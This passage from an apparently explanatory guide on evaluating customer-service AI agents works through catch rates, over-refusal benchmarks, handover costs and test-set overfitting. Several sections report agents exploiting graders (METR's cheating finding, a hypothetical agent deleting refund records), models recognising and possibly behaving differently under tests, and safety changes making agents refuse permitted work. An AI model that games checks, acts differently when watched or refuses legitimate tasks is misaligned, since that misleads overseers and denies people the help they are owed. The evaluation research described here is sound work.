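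Suppose the shop ends up with 20 harmful faults. Twelve resemble failures that are already in the suite, and eight are of new kinds.

| Type of fault | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like past failures | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| New kinds | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| All | 20 | 13 | 65% |

The overall figure of 65% depends on the mix of faults the engineers planted and doesn't describe either group. The same suite would catch about 85% if they had planted 18 familiar faults and two new ones, and about 32% if they had planted two familiar faults and 18 new ones. A team that reports only the total can raise it by planting more faults of the kinds the suite already tests for.

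Twenty faults are enough to show that the two rates differ (p = 0.004 by Fisher's exact test) but too few to estimate either rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to almost 100% for familiar faults and from 3% to 65% for new kinds.

The shop should apply the same split to the regressions that reach customers. Suppose the engineers introduce ten familiar faults and ten new ones in a year. At these catch rates, about one familiar fault and seven or eight new ones would reach customers. Almost every incident would then be of a new kind, as expected from a suite that works well on familiar faults. If familiar faults kept reaching customers, something would be wrong with the cases or the gate.

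Failures with the same symptom can have different causes, so the team should define in writing what counts as a repeat before the year starts. The person who applies that rule should not know which incidents already have a case in the suite. The team should also divide the counts by the number of releases, because a team that releases half as often will usually have fewer regressions with or without a suite.

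### Catching the rest after release

If a suite catches only a quarter of new kinds of fault, the shop needs other ways to find them and to limit the damage. One way is a gradual rollout, which gives the new version to a small, random group of customers while everyone else stays on the old one. Each customer should stay on one version so that faults in long or interrupted conversations have time to appear.

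Trying the new version on a small group exposes fewer customers to regressions, but the shop then takes longer to detect them. If 5% of the shop's 1,000 daily requests go to the new version, and complaints double from 2% to 4% of requests, the shop will need about 15 days to detect the rise reliably. It can react much sooner to a double payment, because a single case is enough to act on.

Automatic monitoring can shorten the delay, but its usefulness depends on the signal it tracks. *Blind to What They Can Fix* also tested a general monitor that learned the normal range of many statistics and raised an alarm when any statistic left its range. It missed 5% of the Seaquest failures but raised false alarms for 69% of the changes that had left the program working. The simple rule about successes missed 7% of the failures and raised false alarms for 11% of the working changes. For the shop, a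 count of correctly completed refunds would probably be more useful than an alarm for anything unusual.

To estimate the effect of late detection, the researchers also replayed ten-day Seaquest deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. Without repair, the programs that failed achieved 35% of their normal total. They achieved 46% when their own checks had to call the agent for a repair, and 81% when the general monitor did. Replacing the agent with a perfect repairer but keeping the programs' own weak checks added only one percentage point to the 46%.

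*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an attempt by OpenAI to predict problems in real use by giving a candidate model a representative sample of past production conversations and counting its misbehaviour. OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools, in traffic from its GPT-5 series. When the frequency of a kind changed significantly between versions, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Predicting the actual rate was harder, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5 and occasional errors of about a factor of ten, according to a summary in The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). The summary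 adds that, across all 20 kinds, the simulation had a less clear advantage over assuming that the previous version's rate would continue.

Such a simulation finds common problems that nobody has turned into a test case. It would rarely include the shop's double refund, which occurs in one request in a thousand, so it doesn't replace the suite.

### Measuring whether a suite reduces regressions

Measuring whether a suite reduces regressions requires comparing teams that have one with teams that don't. A gradual rollout doesn't provide this comparison, because it compares two versions of an agent. A team that compares its regressions in the year before it had a suite with those in the year after can't separate the suite's effect from that of better models, more experienced engineers or fewer releases.

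A company with many agents could give its teams suites in random order. If it has 24 teams and gives four more of them a suite each month, 12 teams will have one in the third month and 12 won't, and a new model that arrives that month will affect both groups. Auditors who don't know which teams have a suite should check the same number of random requests before and after every release. The teams' own reports would be unreliable, because engineers who have just built a suite will be looking harder for failures. The main result is the number of regressions per release that reach users, counted separately for familiar and new kinds. The company should also compare how often the teams release and how much useful work their agents complete, since a team could avoid regressions by changing very little.

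If 10% of releases carry a regression that reaches users, and a suite cuts that to 6%, the study would need about 720 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice, because releases from one team tend to resemble each other.

With less effort, a single team can answer the narrower question of how many versions blocked by its suite over a year would have served customers worse. It can run each blocked version on copies of real requests, with payments switched off, and compare the results with the old version's on the same requests. This wouldn't show whether the suite had made the team's engineers more careful or more careless.

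Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a randomized or staggered trial of this kind in these accounts, and the experiments on gates and repairs described earlier used benchmarks and simulated tasks. Anthropic's gradual rollouts could show how much harm its evaluations still miss if it chose the first users at random and published the results, but it does not commit to doing either in the postmortem.

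## Checking that the agent did not pass by doing less

An agent that does nothing can pass some tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. But the grader only checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that never looks at the ticket also passes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty run satisfied 5 of 115 retail tasks.

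A suite built from failures can be more prone to this problem, because many failures are things the agent shouldn't have done. If 30 of the shop's 50 cases began as wrongful refunds, and each requires only that the order shows no refund, an agent that does nothing scores 60%, the same as the old version. The engineers can measure this by running two dummy agents through the suite, one that does nothing and one that hands every request to a person.

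They should also give the cases that require an action their own score. *WorkBench* (2024), a set of 690 simulated office tasks, includes 122 that require no action. One agent got 77% of those right and only 2% of the others, so most of its 16% overall score came from tasks that required no action.

A repair rarely stops an agent completely, but it can push it in that direction. Suppose the shop's engineers respond to the wrongful payments by telling the agent to be careful with refunds. The agent may then:

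- refuse customers who are owed money
- ask customers to confirm details they have already given
- hand over requests it could have finished
- make fewer tool calls, which leaves less room for a wrong one but may miss facts it needs
- give shorter answers, with fewer false statements but less useful information.

Any of these can turn a failed case into a pass. Shorter answers can also make the work worse, as Anthropic found with Claude Code's length limits. Extra confirmation can defeat its purpose, because people who see too many prompts start to trust the system without checking or stop noticing the warnings. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites decades of research on both effects.

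### Pairing each case with its opposite

Anthropic tests Claude's web search both on questions that need a search and on questions that don't, because "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization". A team that tests only questions that need a search may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic wanted to prevent needless searches without weakening Claude's ability to do extensive research. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests, and Anthropic still adds cases as new problems appear. It doesn't publish search rates from before and after, so readers can't tell from its account how well the method worked.

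The two cases in a pair should differ only in the fact that decides the answer. The coat case is best paired with the same message about the same coat, bought 20 days earlier instead of 45. The engineers should count a pair as passed only if the agent gets both cases right. An agent that refuses everyone passes half of the individual cases but none of the pairs, and so does an agent that pays everyone.

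Handovers need paired tests too. The telecom policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) requires the agent to transfer a customer to a person "if and only if" the request is beyond what the agent can do. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a grader for rules like this one. It checks whether the conversation warranted a handover and whether the agent's last reply made one, and passes the agent only if the answers match. The grader would fail an agent in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) that told a customer why it couldn't move a refund from PayPal to a gift card, then transferred the customer to a person anyway.

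For agents that ask questions, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses precision, the share of questions that address a real gap in the instructions, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that never asks a question scores zero. If two facts are missing and the agent finds both by asking 50 questions, its recall is 100% but its precision is 4%, and it scores about 8%.

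### How much useful work agents lose

Researchers first measured over-refusal in chat. XSTest (2024) and OR-Bench (2025) gave models harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones and graded the written replies. These benchmarks could not show whether an agent would finish a permitted task.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested agents directly in *AgentBoundary*. They took harmful tasks and, keeping the tools and workflow the same, wrote three variants of each: one that disguised the harm, one that was plainly harmless, and one that looked risky but was permitted. They ran 17 combinations of model and harness on 1,000 of these task families. The table shows some of the results.

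| System | Disguised harmful tasks handled safely | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with GuardAgent | 99.9% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with trained correction | 99.5% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 66.4% | 90.2% |

GuardAgent writes a program that checks the agent's tool calls. With GPT-5.5, it raised safety by 0.4 points but reduced permitted work by 10.5 points. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same guard raised safety from 91.2% to 98.9% and left permitted work almost unchanged. A team therefore has to measure how a guard affects permitted work on its own agent.

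The trained correction is a small model that rewrites the agent's reasoning before each action. It doubled the permitted work GPT-5.5 did without reducing safety on the disguised tasks. But across all four kinds of task, GPT-5.5's safety score fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

The uncensored Qwen model completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks, so a fairly small model can do most of them, and lack of ability probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5.5's failures. But the tasks were designed to look risky, so the 28.7% figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.5 completes ordinary requests. The grading is also imprecise. People and the automatic grader gave helpfulness scores within one point of each other in 91% of comparisons, but the scale runs from 0 to 3 and the pass mark is 2, so one point can separate a pass from a fail.

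Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code received 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, with each run ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests, up from 76.6% for Sonnet 4.6, but its success on permitted requests fell from 97.3% to 91.6%. That fall equals about three or four of the 61 prompts, so its exact size is uncertain. In Anthropic's chat tests without a system prompt, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0.40% to 0.59%, so a team that relied on those tests would have seen almost no problem.

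An agent can refuse most malicious requests and still complete permitted ones. Claude Mythos 5 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and succeeded on 99.6% of the permitted ones. Anthropic says the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, refuses malicious requests about as often as other recent Claude models and still helps with permitted security work.

The same system card has a good example of paired cases in BBQ, a bias test that asks questions about people, such as which of two book club organizers was forgetful. The text contains the answer in one version of a question but not in the other, where the model should say that it can't tell. From Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 97.5% to 98.6%, while accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 88.1% to 72.4%. Anthropic attributes almost all of the fall to Sonnet 5 choosing "cannot be determined" when the text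 gave the answer. A suite with only the unanswerable questions would have shown an improvement.

Training can cause much larger losses in small models. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on about 19,000 examples of refused harmful requests and ordinary tool use. Its safety rate on harmful tasks rose from 60.8% to 100%, but its success rate fell from 64% to 17% on a difficult set of ordinary tasks and from 85.6% to 64.8% on an easier set. The developers of the training data had reported little loss of usefulness, but Sun and colleagues say that those developers tested on less demanding tasks. This was one training run on one small model, so the size of the loss may not carry over to others.

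Sun and colleagues also put 20 examples of refused harmful requests into the conversation before giving the agent an ordinary task. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing no ordinary tasks to refusing 14.8% of them, while a larger Qwen model refused 0.8%. Engineers who paste correct refusals into a prompt as examples should therefore check whether the agent starts refusing ordinary tasks.

Two smaller studies also found that how much harmless tool use is lost depends on the model and the strength of the change. In a pilot in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), refusal training left 94.9 to 99.0% of harmless tool calls intact in three setups, but two other models stopped calling tools on harmless requests. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta and Saha (2026) strengthened refusal by changing models' internal activations. Unsafe tool calls nearly disappeared only at strengths that also suppressed harmless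 tool use or made the output worse.

### What to measure beside the pass rate

The most important measurement is how many ordinary requests the agent completes, because a count of refusals can be misleading. In one experiment in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a version of Qwen2.5-7B without explicit safety checks refused fewer harmless tasks, but its score for carrying them out fell from 0.61 to 0.42. The shop should track four things for every version:

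| Measurement | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | Run both versions on a random sample of past requests and count the correct results |
| Refusals, handovers and questions | Count each separately, and have people label a sample as necessary or needless |
| Cost and time | Record turns, tool calls, tokens, response time and cost per completed request |
| Success on hard tasks | Keep a separate set of long or difficult requests that the old version can usually handle |

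People need definitions to label an agent's questions consistently. *LHAW* (2026) counts a question as unnecessary if the task already states the answer, and as redundant if the agent has already asked much the same thing.

The suite should measure token use per completed request, because an agent that gives up early uses fewer tokens and looks efficient. It should also score hard tasks separately, because the results from Sun and colleagues suggest that a large drop in performance can go unnoticed on easy tasks.

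### Comparing versions at the same handover rate

Handing over more requests lowers an agent's error rate even if the agent hasn't improved. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model got 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts wrong. Among the 80% of answers it was most confident in, only 2.6% were wrong.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this confuses comparisons. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of. The paper therefore compares systems at the same *coverage*, the share of questions answered, and measures *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong.

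Suppose the shop's old version hands over 50 of 1,000 requests and makes 95 mistakes on the rest, an error rate of 10%. The new version hands over 200 and makes 40 mistakes, an error rate of 5%. To compare them fairly, the engineers can rank the requests by the old version's confidence, measured for example by how often repeated runs agree, and hand over the 200 least certain. If the old version also makes 40 mistakes on the other 800, the new version is only more cautious. If it makes 60, the new version is better at handling requests, at choosing which ones to hand over, or both.

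Engineers can judge whether the agent hands over the right requests by checking how many of them it would have got wrong. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls withheld answers that would have been right "lost value". One method in the paper referred 12.3% of questions for review and reduced wrong answers from about 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%. Referring the same number at random would have removed only about 1.6 points, so the method selected questions better than chance. But if the referrals account for the whole reduction, the model would have answered about two-thirds of the referred questions correctly.

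### When doing less is the right result

Sometimes the old version was doing too much. If the shop's agent mistakenly refunded 30 customers a day, a good repair should reduce refunds by 30 a day. If they fall by 80, the shop should check whether the other 50 customers were owed money.

For handovers, the right amount depends on costs. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies it to agents. If the person would get the request right, the agent should hand it over when:

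chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of the person's time

If a wrongful refund costs the shop $80 and a person's time to handle a request costs $6, the agent should hand a refund request to a person whenever its chance of getting it wrong is above 7.5%. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs only $2, the agent should never hand over that question. The shop can't assume the agent's own estimate of its accuracy is right, since *Act or Escalate?* found that some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it.

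A handover may also leave the customer worse off, besides taking up a person's time. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that a handover rate can't show whether a system is acceptable, because it doesn't show what happens to the requests afterwards. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When software passed a chat to a person after detecting frustration, customers were six percentage points more likely to make contact again than customers whose chats people had handled throughout, and their ratings were 0.93 points lower. When staff stepped in on their own initiative before the software did, ratings fell by 0.52 points. The frustrated customers may have had harder problems, so late handovers may not explain the whole difference.

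### Working out whether the repair was worth it

Suppose 30 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests resemble the cases in its suite. If success on those requests rises from 60% to 94%, the new version avoids about ten failures a day:

30 × (0.94 − 0.60) = 10.2

The other 970 requests are so numerous that a small decline cancels this gain:

10.2 / 970 = 1.05 percentage points

If the agent used to handle 95% of the other requests correctly and now handles less than 93.9%, the shop has more failures than before, even though the agent's score on the suite rose 34 points.

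This calculation assumes that pass rates in the suite match success rates in production. They probably don't, because the suite contains requests the old version had failed, and the engineers could see the cases while they worked. If success on the 30 similar requests rose from 85% to 95% in production, the new version avoids three failures a day, and a fall of 0.3 percentage points on the other requests would cancel that gain.

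The calculation also assumes that all failures cost the same. If they don't, the fall that cancels the gain is:

(failures avoided × cost of each) / (other requests × cost of a failure there)

The table uses the original gain of 10.2 fewer failures a day, at $80 each. The last column applies the earlier sample-size formula, with an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a starting success rate of 95%.

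| Cost of a failure on other requests | Fall that cancels the gain | Requests needed per version to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| $8, for a person to correct a mistake | 10.5 points | About 130 |
| $80, the same as a wrongful refund | 1.05 points | About 7,400 |
| $200, for an honest customer who leaves | 0.42 points | About 44,000 |

If other failures do little harm, the repair is worth making even when it causes a noticeable loss elsewhere, and a small sample will show whether that loss is too large. But when other failures are serious, losing four customers a day cancels the gain, and the shop would need about a month and a half of traffic on each version to detect the decline reliably.

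The calculation should also include handovers to staff, which cost $6 each. Avoiding 10.2 wrongful refunds saves $816 a day, enough to pay for 136 handovers. If the new version reaches its 94% by sending 150 more requests a day to staff, the shop spends more on the extra handovers than it saves on refunds.

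## Checking that the improvement extends beyond the known cases

Even if the shop has checked that its new version still pays the customers it should, the 34-point gain on the 50 known cases may poorly predict how the agent will handle next month's requests. The fixes may work only for the wording of those cases, or the agent may have found a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. It may also recognize when it is being tested and behave better than it does with customers.

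### Fitting the known cases

An engineer who reads a case can write a rule that covers only that case, like the earlier rule about coats. Automated editors do this too. In He's first experiment, one revision contained the answer to the failed question, although the prompt included an instruction to leave it out.

A model may also have learned the cases during training. In February 2026, OpenAI tested for this in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from public software projects. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details that its own prompts hadn't revealed. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer in the strongest examples.

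All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave details of a fix when prompted with only the task's ID. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models had memorized, so the audit proves that they had been exposed to some tasks but doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

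The best evidence that seeing the tasks in training raised scores at all is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which wasn't in the task description. The model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI also found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks it reviewed by hand. It had picked those tasks because an earlier model, o3, did not solve them consistently, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

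The same questioning found less memorization in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended instead. OpenAI later rejected it because of its broken tasks, so a lack of memorization doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is sound.

A rented model probably hasn't trained on the shop's private cases, but the shop can leak them by pasting them into the prompt as examples or adding them to training data. The engineers can search the prompt and the training data for text from the suite. They can also change the names, phrasing and order of facts in each case while keeping the fact that decides the answer. If the agent passes the original and usually fails the reworded version, the repair depends on the original wording.

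### Exploiting the grader

An agent that exploits its grader can make a score almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task ruled out. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

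The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks.

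The shop's agent could cheat in a similar way. The double-refund case passes if the refunds on the order total $80. An agent that can edit order records might pay the customer twice and delete one refund entry. The engineers can catch this by comparing the order with the payment company's records, which the agent can't change.

Suppose the engineers read the traces of the 47 passing trials and find that the agent exploited the grader in six of them. The pass rate is 94% if they count those six as passes, 82% if they count them as failures, and 93% if they exclude them. They should use 82%, because the agent didn't do the task in those six trials. They also have to read the old version's passing traces just as closely, or they will find exploits only in the new version.

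METR believes the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The shop should therefore give both versions the same instructions and state clearly which methods it doesn't allow.

### Recognizing the test

Models can identify most conventional tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete runs by another copy of the same model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled these shares as tests:

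| Source of the runs | Labelled as a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Real conversations replayed with a new response | 5.1% |
| Conventional evaluations, by type | 98.9% to 100% |

The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

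Recognizing a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently, which is harder to establish. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples. Deception was less common in test environments where awareness was more common, but there was no consistent link within single environments. Apollo Research therefore no longer treats the overall pattern as clear evidence that GPT-5 behaves better when it notices a test, though it still can't rule out that GPT-5 behaves worse in real use.

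Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. This awareness may also increase during training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that the rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run.

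An experiment can separate cause from correlation by changing whether the model thinks it is being evaluated while keeping the task the same. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* does this by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations. The researchers had trained the model to behave differently when evaluated, for example by using Python type hints only then. With the pattern added, the model behaved in a test as it would in deployment. This shows that the method can reveal a difference the researchers already knew about, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

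Engineers who rent a model and can't change its activations can still change the clues that a case is a test. A case made from a real conversation starts with few such clues, but the engineers may have added some by shortening the message, inventing a customer called "Test User" or freezing the date two years in the past. They can run the case several times with these changes and several times without them. A consistent difference in the pass rate means that the changes affect the agent, even if it never mentions a test. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also recommends making tests resemble real use and limiting what models learn about evaluations in training.

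OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how to replay recent conversations realistically by removing the old model's last response and having the new model write another. Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing, and because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do damage.

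Researchers had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. It had the record of the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. The same model did both the simulating and the judging, so a stronger judge might still notice differences.

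### A ladder of tests

The shop can find out how far its improvement extends by running both versions on cases less and less related to the ones the engineers used.

| Test | How the shop builds it | What a gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases | The 50 cases the engineers worked from | The original mistakes have stopped |
| Reworded cases | The same situations with different names and phrasing | The repair doesn't depend on the wording |
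| New cases with the same cause | Other incidents with that cause, which nobody used for the repair | The repair covers the cause |
| Later failures | Failures collected after the engineers froze the new version | The repair helps with the failures that customers now meet |
| Random sample of real use | Requests chosen without regard to the result | The agent is better overall |

Failures collected after engineers freeze a version have an advantage over cases they set aside earlier, because nobody can have used the new failures to make or select the change. This advantage lasts only while they leave the version unchanged, since any further edit could be a response to those failures.

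Suppose the shop gathers 100 new cases with the same causes as the known ones. The old version passes 58 and the new version passes 77, a gain of 19 points. The shop then collects 100 later failures. The old version passes 40 and the new version passes 45, a gain of 5 points.

| Test | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 known cases | 60% | 94% | 34 points |
| 100 new cases with the same causes | 58% | 77% | 19 points |
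| 100 later failures | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

The repairs also help with cases outside the known set. If the new version fixed 25 of the new cases with the same causes and broke six, the paired test gives a p-value of about 0.0009. But the gain is 15 points smaller than on the known cases. Some of the difference may come from narrow rules, and some from luck in choosing this version.

The five-point gain is much less certain. If the new version fixed 20 of the later failures and broke 15 others, the p-value is 0.50, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about 17.

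Even if the figure is accurate, it isn't a sign of overfitting. Later failures have many causes, and the engineers only worked on some of them. If a quarter of the later failures share a cause with the known cases, and the new version gains 19 points on that quarter and nothing on the rest, the overall gain will be:

0.25 × 19 = 4.75 points

The engineers should therefore sort the later failures by cause before comparing the versions. A gain of 19 points on familiar causes and none on new ones would mean the repairs work but the shop has other problems to fix. If the gain on familiar causes were also close to zero, the repairs wouldn't be working on current requests.

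Only the random sample can show whether the agent has improved overall, but a repair like this one is hard to detect in it. If 30 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests resemble its cases, a 19-point gain on them prevents about six failures a day and raises the overall success rate by less than 0.6 points. At a starting success rate of 90%, the shop would need about 42,000 requests per version to detect that increase reliably. A smaller sample is still worth running because it can reveal a large loss on ordinary requests.

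### Whose failures the shop collects

The result on later failures also depends on which version was serving customers when they occurred. Suppose the shop split its requests evenly between the two versions while it collected the 100 failures, and 54 came from the old version and 46 from the new one. It then ran both versions on all 100 failures.

| Source of the failures | Passed by old version | Passed by new version | Difference |
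|---|---|---|---|
| 54 failures of the old version | 12 | 32 | +37 points |
| 46 failures of the new version | 28 | 13 | −33 points |
| All 100 | 40 | 45 | +5 points |

If the shop had released the new version to everyone and collected only its failures, it would have concluded that the new version was much worse than the old one. The collection would contain only cases that the new version got wrong, so it would leave out those that only the old version would have failed. Regression to the mean explains the 13 cases that the new version passes on a second attempt, but rerunning the cases doesn't remove the bias, because some of the other failures come from real weaknesses that the old version doesn't share.

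If the old version stays live while the engineers test the new one in private, the bias goes the other way and makes almost any new version look better than it is. Most teams build their suites this way.

OpenAI uses a set of production prompts built around cases its existing models handled badly. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested how well the prompts predict real changes, using them as the standard tests in the comparison described earlier. They predicted the direction of change correctly seven times out of 13, while the replay method did so 12 times.

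This is the most direct evidence that a set of past failures can be a poor guide to a new version's general behaviour. But the comparison is small, and even in the most favourable case the paired test gives a p-value of 0.06. The misbehaviours were types of forbidden content in chat, so the result may not apply to refund mistakes.

Random replays have serious limits too. The method's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the replay software and the live product. OpenAI also says the method can't measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

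The shop should collect failures from both versions during the same weeks, over equal numbers of requests, and search for them equally hard. The timing matters because the mix of requests changes. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of that variation.

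### How repeated use wears out a test set

A hidden test set stops being a fair test if the shop uses it to choose between versions. If 20 candidates each have a true pass rate of 80% and their errors are independent, the best will score about 90% on 50 cases by luck. The shop will release that version expecting it to beat a typical candidate by 10 points, but it will pass only about 80% of new cases.

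Using more hidden cases reduces the problem. With 500, the best of the 20 would score about 83%. Successive versions of an agent also tend to make many of the same mistakes, so luck would raise the best score less than it does in this example.

The problem grows if the engineers use each score to decide what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrated this with an attack on the leaderboards of Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Competitors predict hidden labels and see their score on some of them. The attacker submits sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The kept sets agree with the scored labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up those small advantages.

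Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 simulated labels. The combined guesses appeared to do much better than chance on those labels but scored about 50% on 8,000 others. An engineer who keeps every edit that raises the hidden score and combines those edits in one version is unintentionally doing much the same thing.

### Revealing less with each test

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to use a hidden set many times by revealing very little each time. The method, Thresholdout, compares scores on the known and hidden data. If the scores are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, the analyst gets the hidden score with random noise added.

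For example, if the shop's agent passes 94% of the known cases and 91% of the hidden ones, the engineers learn only that there is no sign of overfitting. If it passes 65% of the hidden cases, they might be shown 68% instead. They can then tell that something is wrong, but not which small edits moved the score.

The number of checks the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of checks that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of the set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this limit on checks that reveal overfitting as a weakness and proposes another method that gives only yes-or-no answers.

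The guarantee assumes that both sets are independent random samples from the same source, but a suite of selected failures is not a random sample. The shop's hidden set is also too small. With 50 cases and a true pass rate of 80%, chance can move the score by about 11 points in either direction. To avoid constant false alarms, the shop would have to ignore gaps smaller than that, and the added noise would make the method even less sensitive.

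Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is simpler. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. One version calculates the margin from the data. If s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the candidate and the previous best, and n is the number of cases, then:

margin = s / √n

Suppose a candidate fixes six of 50 hidden cases and breaks four. Its gain of four percentage points is below the 6.4-point margin, so the engineers see the old score again. If another candidate fixes nine and breaks one, its 16-point gain exceeds the 6.0-point margin, so they see the new score.

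In the simulated attack, the Ladder's scores were inflated by no more than the luck expected from choosing the best of many random guesses. It doesn't remove that luck, and Blum and Hardt prove that no scoring method can remove it completely. For k submissions, their guarantee limits the error to a multiple of:

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 20 candidates and 50 cases, this comes to about 0.52, or 52 points, so the guarantee is useless for a suite of that size. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error. An error of five points would require about 8,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The requirement also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. The shop would face the same problem if several engineers each kept their own best score and shared what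 they learned.

These are worst-case limits, and ordinary use may do much less damage. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, where the public scores were based on 3,600 hidden labels. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's normal method. They suggest that people already follow the Ladder's rule if they only check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their best one. The shop can't rely on this result, because its hidden set is about 70 times smaller.

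### Rules for hidden and rotating cases

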